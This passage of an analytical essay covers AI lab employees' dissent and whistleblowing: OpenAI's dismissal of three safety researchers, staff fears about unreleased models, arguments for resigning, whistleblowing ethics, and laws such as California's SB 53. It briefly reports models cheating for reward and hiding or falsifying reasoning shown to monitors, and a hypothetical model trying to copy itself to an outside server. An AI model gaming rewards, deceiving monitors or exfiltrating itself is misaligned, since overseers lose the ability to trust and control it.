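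The timing fits either explanation. All three researchers had criticised the direction of AI development on social media in September, which fits the theory of a pretext. On 11 September Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so. But the researchers' work on readable reasoning and their contact with outsiders would also have made them obvious people to question about that leak. Hundreds of OpenAI employees had signed the July letter, so if speaking out was the reason, the company picked three from a large group.

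OpenAI's silence is also hard to interpret. In April 2024 it dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner has said that the company told him exactly what he had done wrong, but that it really fired him for taking security concerns to the board. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that being specific made OpenAI look worse that time. The company may have learned to say less, whether or not it has good reasons for a dismissal.

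An independent reviewer could find out much more by reading the investigation file and comparing these dismissals with others. If OpenAI had also dismissed salespeople who discussed sensitive plans with customers on Signal, a pretext would seem much less likely than if it had only warned them. The board's safety committee could commission such a review, but OpenAI has not said whether it has.

On 29 October twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Altman what the three had shared and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They also asked him to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information. They wanted answers by 13 November, but none has become public. The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR. Instead, OpenAI signed an agreement with METR in November, though on narrower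 terms than METR had proposed.

Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outside groups. This is second-hand evidence from someone in dispute with the company, but it is plausible. Even if the dismissals were justified, staff who don't know what the three did can't tell how to avoid being dismissed too. OpenAI could reduce that fear without discussing anyone's case, by publishing the rules for contact with assessors that the researchers had asked for.

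### Staff fears about unreleased models

By November, employees' concerns had moved from the pace of research to particular models. More than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

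The sources described models that had become better at cheating for reward and sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false version for the monitors. If they were right, the ability to monitor models' reasoning, which Korbak and Balesni had wanted to protect, was already getting weaker. Employees also feared that executives would put profit first, and several thought their leaders did not grasp how serious the risks had become.

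OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that its responsibility began in training and that it might hold back "even when it costs us". It noted that it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to strengthen security. That delay is a more useful answer than a promise, though Anthropic did not say how long it lasted or who asked for it.

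The report doesn't show what share of employees hold these views. Its sources were anonymous, whereas in September researchers at three labs had published similar fears under their own names. The dismissals may have frightened people out of speaking openly, but these sources were describing unreleased models, which has always given employees good reason to stay anonymous.

### Did dissent change any decisions?

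A decision that follows a protest may have other causes. The protest is more likely to have influenced the decision if someone involved in making it says the protest changed their mind, or if the company did what the protesters asked and had no other obvious reason to do it.

OpenAI paused training in August, shortly after the July letter. Nolan writes that OpenAI and Anthropic paused training partly in response to the growing concern. But the Hugging Face break-in and the early warnings about Astra gave OpenAI stronger reasons to pause. The signatories had not asked for a pause, and Coxon had not yet resigned. OpenAI did use Wang's word "pacing" in the title of its announcement, so the campaign had at least influenced how the company described its decision. The 11-day halt in September came after Coxon's post, but a monitor's alert triggered it.

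Dissent more plausibly influenced Anthropic's decision to admit outside assessors. Amodei made this commitment four days after Coxon resigned, while employees were pressing their executives to act. Joe Benton, a safety researcher, had also left Anthropic about two weeks before the essay to work on independent evaluations (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*).

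However, Amodei wrote that he had changed his mind over several months, and Anthropic had already called in June for the industry to slow or suspend development, as AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) points out. Altman said that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks. METR had also just finished an investigation there, showing that a lab could let outsiders in. The resignation may well have brought the announcement forward or made it harder to weaken, but nobody who made the decision has said that Coxon caused it.

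Korbak stayed at OpenAI and helped METR produce its report. He says he also argued inside the company that METR needed more access. Coxon, a researcher at another company, described the report as a shock, and its evidence helped persuade him to leave.

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra 20 days after Coxon's post, but said the reason was the model's behaviour in tests. No public evidence connects the decision to the letter or the resignation. If employees' objections changed the outcome, they probably did so through the ordinary internal review.

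The political effects are real but easy to exaggerate. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the post with uniting three senators behind one bill, which years of hearings had failed to do. Senator Ted Cruz said he had read the whole thread and found it highly concerning. But he and Senator Bernie Sanders were already working on AI legislation, according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* (2026). Representative Ted Lieu called the post "exhibit number 739" for a bill he already supported. Coxon's resignation clearly led the speaker of New York's city council to invite him to a hearing in October alongside the big AI companies.

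### Should a worried scientist leave?

Coxon and Hubinger largely agreed about the danger, but one left and the other stayed. The case for leaving can be set out as follows:

1. Building more powerful AI at the present speed carries an unacceptable risk of catastrophe.
2. A researcher at a frontier lab helps to build it.
3. Nobody should help with such dangerous work unless their presence reduces the danger by more than their work adds to it.
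4. One researcher's presence does not reduce the danger by that much.

Therefore, a researcher who thinks the work too dangerous should leave.

People who reject the premise about the level of risk have no reason to resign over it. Many who stay accept the premise but disagree with Coxon about what an individual contributes and can prevent.

How much a researcher helps to build dangerous AI depends on the job. Coxon's work on pretraining made models more capable. Someone who tests models for deception adds much less to the danger, although a lab also needs those tests before it can sell the product. The usual objection to resigning is that the lab would hire a replacement, and if the replacement is 95% as productive, the resignation removes only 5% of one person's work. But good researchers are hard to replace, which is why labs pay them enormous sums, and the objection gets weaker with every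 additional person who leaves.

Some people would reject this whole calculation. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons but is offered a job developing them. If George refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job and push the research further. Williams thought George could still reasonably refuse, because people have a special responsibility for what they themselves do. Coxon's remark about feeling complicit expresses a similar idea. On this view, the argument for leaving doesn't need the premise about influence. But the view is hard to apply to a safety researcher whose work might prevent a catastrophe, because leaving to avoid complicity could lead to other people's deaths.

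The case for staying also has four premises:

1. The lab will continue its work whether or not one worried researcher stays.
2. People inside the lab see dangers early and can influence decisions that outsiders cannot.
3. The researcher would use that influence even when it was personally costly.
4. Using it would do more good than leaving and speaking out.

Therefore, the researcher should stay.

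The lab will almost certainly continue without any one person. The evidence on whether employees can influence a lab from inside is mixed. Korbak helped outsiders investigate a serious incident, which he could not have done after resigning, and OpenAI's researchers seem to have helped stop GPT-6.1 Astra. But OpenAI's executives reportedly disregarded the two employees who warned about monitoring.

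The premise about using influence when it requires a sacrifice deserves the most suspicion, because it is the easiest one for a well-paid employee to believe. Hirschman discussed officials who doubted the Vietnam War but stayed in President Lyndon Johnson's administration. Their colleagues got used to them, and Johnson would greet one of them, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". The doubters could feel they had done their duty, and the president could feel he had heard both sides, while the war went on. A lab employee known as a pessimist could easily end up in the same position. One precaution is to write down in advance what would make you resign, such as the lab releasing a model that had failed a particular test, and give the list to a friend who will hold you to it.

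Whether leaving does more good depends partly on what the researcher does next. Coxon reached a vast audience, but he can resign only once, and what he knows about Anthropic's models will soon be out of date. Benton chose to evaluate AI systems independently, which could let him keep gathering evidence about them without building them. Now that labs have begun to admit outside assessors, more researchers could do the same. A researcher who joins a rival lab may end up doing the same work there.

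Coxon had more reason to leave than Hubinger did. A pretraining researcher like Coxon adds directly to a model's power and has little control over its safeguards. As head of an alignment team, Hubinger had more influence over safety and would have been harder to replace with someone equally worried. He also used his position to confirm publicly what Coxon had said, which made the resignation more credible.

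A group can change what a lab does, though both arguments treat the researcher as acting alone. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, the company's work for the Pentagon, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract, and its head of cloud computing reportedly told staff that the backlash had been terrible for the company. That remark is much better evidence that the protest led to the decision than the timing alone. The employees had asked for a specific decision, and some had shown that they would leave over it. The 394 OpenAI employees who signed the July letter could make a similar demand, such as asking the company to delay a model until an outside assessor has finished testing it.

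## When is an employee justified in going outside the company?

An employee who resigns can criticise a lab in general terms without revealing its test results. A whistleblower usually goes further and gives specific information about a danger to someone outside the normal chain of command. This often breaks a promise of confidentiality, and the whistleblower may be wrong about the danger. People therefore often think that whistleblowing needs a justification, but hesitate to call it a duty because whistleblowers so often lose their jobs (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022).

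In a hypothetical case, a lab in San Francisco wants its staff to start using a new model as a research agent on Monday. In tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model tried to copy itself to an outside server in 2 of 600 trials. The lab has blocked the method the model used, and the chief executive is satisfied. A safety researcher who ran the tests thinks the model will find another way to copy itself out. The researcher has argued with the team lead, written to the compliance team and appealed to the board's safety committee, and lost each time. Nobody has been harmed, the lab has broken no law, and the trial records are confidential.

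### De George's conditions

The philosopher Richard De George developed what The Ethics Centre's *Corporate whistleblowing* describes as the standard framework in business ethics. He thought an employee may blow the whistle if three conditions hold:

1. The company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to its employees or the public.
2. The employee has reported the threat to their immediate superior.
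3. If the superior did nothing effective, the employee has tried the other procedures inside the company, up to the board if necessary.

The employee has a duty to blow the whistle if two further conditions hold:

4. The employee has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer of the danger.
5. The employee has good reason to think that going public will bring about the necessary changes, and the chance of success is worth the personal risk.

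The researcher has tried the internal channels but can't show that the model *will* do serious harm, since it may never try to leave again. De George's harm condition, read literally, rules out telling anyone outside the company. It would also have ruled out a warning to outsiders from Morton Thiokol's engineers the night before Challenger's launch, since they knew only that the seals might fail.

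Allowing employees to warn outsiders only when harm is certain is too strict for any technology that fails rarely but badly. Allowing warnings about any possible harm would be too loose, because every frontier model carries some risk and an employee could use that to justify revealing almost anything. American law on government whistleblowers has long used a standard in between, a "substantial and specific" danger. A researcher could probably meet it by describing a model's dangerous behaviour, the tests that showed it and the gap in the safeguards. A colleague who only thinks AI is moving too fast could not meet it, but could still say so publicly without revealing secrets.

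De George was right that employees should try internal channels first, because someone inside may know of a safeguard they haven't heard about. But an employee should be able to skip those channels if the harm would be irreversible before anyone answered, for example if the lab were about to publish a dangerous model's weights for anyone to download. An employee should also be able to skip them if the only people who could hear the complaint are the people it accuses.

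The researcher probably has no duty to go outside the company, because both further conditions are doubtful. The records are confidential, and impartial experts might well disagree about what 2 trials in 600 mean. A more reasonable condition would be evidence that would convince an expert that someone independent should investigate. A regulator, unlike a newspaper's readers, can then request the rest of the records.

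The chance of success is low if the lab has broken no law, since a regulator may have no power to act. De George makes the chance of success a condition because people need not make huge sacrifices for others, according to CIO Wiki. That is fair, but it gives staff less of a duty to warn a weak regulator than a strong one. The size of the harm should count too. A 1% chance of preventing an accident that would kill 10,000 people saves 100 lives on average, and many people would think that worth losing a job for.

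### Davis's complicity theory

Michael Davis, another philosopher, thought De George's account did not fit real whistleblowers. Many speak up after the harm has happened, few manage to prevent it, and some expose wrongdoing that caused no obvious harm. Davis argued that their duty comes from "complicity in wrongdoing rather than from the ability to prevent harm" (quoted in *Whistleblowing*, Oxford University Press).

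On his account, employees who voluntarily joined a legitimate organisation must reveal what they learned through their work there when they believe that the organisation is doing serious moral wrong and that their work will contribute to it if they keep quiet. Both beliefs have to be justified and true.

Davis's theory fits the invented case better in some ways, because it does not require harm or a broken law. The researcher also contributes to the launch, since the lab can cite the tests as proof that it checked the model. But it is unclear whether the lab is doing anything wrong. If the chief executive read the results and honestly concluded that the risk was small, the lab may just be mistaken. The lab would clearly be doing wrong if the chief executive had hidden the two trials from the board.

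Some would say, as Jacob Coxon's resignation post implies, that exposing the public to a catastrophic risk is wrong, however honestly a lab has weighed it. The theory would then give a duty to disclose to everyone at a frontier lab who shares that view and whose work contributes to the risk, so it would no longer help them decide which secrets are worth revealing.

Requiring the beliefs to be true is also too strict. A justified belief should be enough, because if the model never escapes, people may never find out whether the researcher was wrong or the lab was lucky.

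Davis also asks little of people who are not involved. If an accountant at the lab came across the trial records, Davis would assign the accountant little or no duty to speak, because accounting work hardly contributes to the danger. De George's account handles this case better, because the accountant could prevent as much harm as the researcher. But Davis explains well why a scientist who made the model more capable seems to owe the public more than the accountant does.

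An employee can use De George's conditions to decide whether disclosure is permissible, and Davis's to judge how strong the duty is. How strict the conditions should be depends on who receives the information. A regulator that keeps reports confidential can investigate a mistaken one and drop it. Telling a regulator should be permissible if the employee has tried internal channels where possible and has a justified belief in a specific and substantial danger. Publishing test records should require much stronger evidence, and good reason to think the authorities have failed or will fail. Nobody can take back a publication, and if any employee could publish alone, the most alarmed one would decide for everyone, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

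### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had been pressing departing employees to sign broad agreements not to criticise the company or disclose information about it. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Bullock and Arnold (2025) explain that the terms would have barred former staff from criticising OpenAI indefinitely, even on the basis of public facts.

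Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused to sign and so risked losing nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). After press coverage, OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms.

OpenAI could reasonably stop former staff from publishing its source code. A ban on criticism goes much further, because it silences the people best able to compare a lab's public statements with its conduct. It also shows a weakness in De George's account. He thinks people have less of a duty to speak when speaking would seriously harm them, so a company could weaken its employees' duty to warn the public by penalizing those who do. Kokotajlo may have had no duty to give up $2 million, but that was because OpenAI had written the terms that put the money at risk.

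Google DeepMind still had a similar clause in Britain, without the threat to equity, long after OpenAI's apology. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that two researchers who had resigned over Google's military work drew attention to it in October 2026. One of them posted the clause from an agreement he had signed in 2024 and said it banned criticism for ever. Dozens of current staff joined an internal discussion about it. A Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. Google removed the lifelong restriction for new hires but did not change existing contracts.

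British law already voids a contract clause where it would stop a worker from making a legally protected disclosure. But an employee who can't afford a lawyer may obey the clause anyway. One employee suspected that the only purpose of an unenforceable ban was to intimidate people.

### The Right to Warn letter

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, whereas many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

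1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that ban criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by taking away pay or equity that someone has already earned.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism and let staff raise concerns with the public or any of those bodies, as long as they protect trade secrets.
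4. It will not retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The obvious objection to the principle on confidential information is that it seems to let each employee decide when the other processes have failed. The researcher in San Francisco made a case to three groups of people and lost. A frustrated researcher might see what the lab considers a decision as a failure of those processes. A lab with thousands of employees could not rely on keeping any secret that one of them thought dangerous, and a leak might help a rival or a thief copy the model.

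The signatories partly anticipated this. They accepted that staff should not release confidential information unnecessarily, and that once an adequate anonymous process exists, staff should use it first. A company that dislikes public disclosure can therefore make it much rarer by building a process that employees trust. Company leaders also use their own judgement when they decide the public does not need to know, and they have more to gain from silence than employees do.

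That is a good reply, but the letter does not define an "adequate" process or say who decides that one has failed. The independent organisation the letter proposes could make that decision. The researcher would send it the trial records and the lab's answers, and it would judge whether the lab had dealt with the evidence. Neither an angry employee nor the chief executive could then decide alone.

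### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, includes protections for staff at companies that train frontier models. It gives the most protection to "covered employees", whom the Labor Code defines as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research group LawAI, suggests that the definition probably includes most employees whose work relates to AI safety. On a narrow reading, it might include only a few specialists.

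A covered employee may report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come about in one of three ways:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
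- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition leaves out serious dangers that build up gradually. If a chatbot contributed to hundreds of suicides over a year, no single incident would reach the threshold. Sayidali and colleagues report that in January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Concerns like hers would probably not count as a catastrophic risk.

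Staff have more protection if the company has broken the law. According to LawAI, any employee can report a breach of SB 53 to the authorities, such as a misleading public statement about catastrophic risk or a failure to report a critical safety incident within 15 days. The law also requires the largest developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. If a lab skips a test it promised in its framework, it may therefore be breaking the law, and an employee can report it without proving that the model is dangerous.

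The law protects disclosures to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the authority to investigate. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also provide an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates and quarterly reports. OpenAI's written policy does not commit the company to either. The quarterly reports go to all officers and directors except those accused in the disclosure, so directors should learn of a warning that management ignored, though it may take three months.

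An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Under the rules reproduced by FindLaw, the employee must show that the disclosure more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Placing this burden on the company matters because it usually holds the records. A court can also order temporary protection while the case continues, and must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other staff into silence. An employee who wins can recover legal fees.

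The state can fine a company at most $10,000 per violation for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of SB 53. For a large lab, a lawsuit by the employee is a much stronger deterrent than the fine.

### Europe, New York and Congress

The European Union's whistleblower directive covers more people and more kinds of disclosure. Since 2 August 2026, its protections have explicitly covered reports of AI Act breaches. Koivula and Koch list employees, contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former workers among those protected. These people can report inside the company or to the authorities.

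The directive also protects people who go public after reporting to the authorities, if nobody took appropriate action in time, usually within three months. They can go public without reporting first if they reasonably believe that the breach poses an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that the authorities are likely to fail to deal with it, or that reporting to them would risk retaliation.

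The directive protects reports of breaches, but it may also help an insider who reports conduct that is dangerous but seems legal, because a lab that ignores a serious danger may well be breaching its duty under the AI Act to reduce large-scale risks. The insider needs reasonable grounds to believe the information is true, but does not have to be right.

Insiders can also use the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, which accepts anonymous reports and lets officials ask follow-up questions without learning the sender's identity. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the AI Office acknowledges a report within seven working days and normally gives feedback within three months. An employee in San Francisco could probably use the tool, but would find it hard to enforce European rules against an American employer.

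New York's general whistleblower law already protects employees and contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The state's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large AI developers to publish their safety measures and report incidents promptly. The act should help staff mainly by letting them report breaches of these new legal duties. *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity* (Gurrieri, 2026) reports that New York's attorney general, Letitia James, asked AI workers on 17 September 2026 to report dangerous or unlawful conduct. Her office takes confidential complaints through a secure online portal.

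American employees can also report a company to the Securities and Exchange Commission for misleading investors. This option may become more useful at Anthropic, which has had to tell shareholders about its risks since it went public.

The United States still has no federal law written for AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger, which would not have to threaten a minimum number of deaths. They could tell a regulator, a law enforcement agency, a member of Congress, or someone at the company with authority to act. Those who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with twice their lost pay, and no employment contract could waive these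 rights.

Grassley tried in late September 2026 to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single senator can block. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) described the bill as still pending in November. Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons had also offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, but in July the Senate failed to open debate on the defence bill, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. If Congress does not pass Grassley's bill before its session ends in early January, someone will have to reintroduce it.

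Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that a House package would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control, which could replace some of the state rules. Staff would need to check whether the final text kept SB 53's protections.

### Three disclosures

Three people in the invented case want to tell someone about the model that tried to copy itself. The table shows whether the law would protect them from retaliation. The European column assumes they work in an EU country and reasonably suspect a breach of the AI Act.

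| Disclosure | California | European Union | Federal bill, if passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher to a regulator | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Contractor to a journalist | No | Only in limited circumstances | No |
| Employee to an outside evaluator | No, unless the evaluator is a federal body | Usually no | Probably not |

The safety researcher who writes to California's attorney general is almost certainly a covered employee, because the job involves testing whether a model can escape. Evading control is one of the dangers on the law's list, but the researcher must still have reasonable cause to believe that an escape could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cost more than $1 billion. That belief is plausible if the model is also very good at hacking, but much harder to argue for if the model can do little except copy files.

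Even if the law protects the researcher, the attorney general may be unable to act. LawAI notes that the office has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law. The lab did not have to report the two trials as a critical safety incident, because they were part of tests designed to provoke that behaviour. If the model had deceived the lab's monitors during ordinary work in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk, the lab would have had 15 days to report it. If the lab had failed to do so, any employee could have reported that failure.

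Next, suppose a contractor who helped run the trials calls a journalist. California's SB 53 protects neither contractors nor disclosures to the press. Legislators had planned to cover contractors but removed them before passing the bill, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025). Labs often hire contractors to attack their models and look for faults, so the law leaves out some of the people most likely to find a danger. The federal bill would cover the contractor, but not a call to a journalist.

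A contractor in Dublin would be in a better position. They could speak to the journalist and keep the directive's protection if they had told the authorities and received no adequate response, or if they had reasonable grounds to fear imminent danger. Otherwise they would face much the same risk as the contractor in San Francisco.

Finally, suppose an employee on the safety team shows the records to METR. If the lab has approved such conversations, as Anthropic has, the employee is doing their job. Otherwise, the employee has little protection, because METR is neither a government authority nor part of the lab's management. Tomek Korbak's dispute with OpenAI over his contact with METR shows how easily a lab and an employee can disagree about what the lab had approved. Under SB 53, the employee could instead give the records to the US government's model testers, because they belong to a federal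 authority.

It makes little sense to protect staff who report to an official who may not understand the records, but not staff who report to an expert who would. California could fix this without protecting every leak. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the state's governor signed a law that month setting up a system for certifying independent AI evaluators. Legislators could let staff disclose dangers to certified evaluators who agree to keep trade secrets confidential. They would also need to protect the evaluators, because SB 53 does not shield them from retaliation for making their own reports, according to LawAI.

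### How many insiders use these routes?

Nobody outside the labs has good figures on how many employees seek help outside the company or know their rights. News Anyway's *Meet the AI Whistleblowers Risking Everything to Expose Big Tech’s Blind Spots* (2026) claims that the number of people contacting the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) has tripled since early 2025, but it gives no source or starting number, so the increase could be from 5 people to 15. AIWI has also designed an anonymous survey for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, with questions about whether they know their company's reporting channels and their legal rights. It does not appear to have published any results, so there is no reliable percentage for either.

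The first official figures may come from California, where the attorney general must publish anonymised information about covered employees' reports every year from January 2027. A low number would be hard to interpret without a survey of staff who reported nothing, as with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's dissent procedure.
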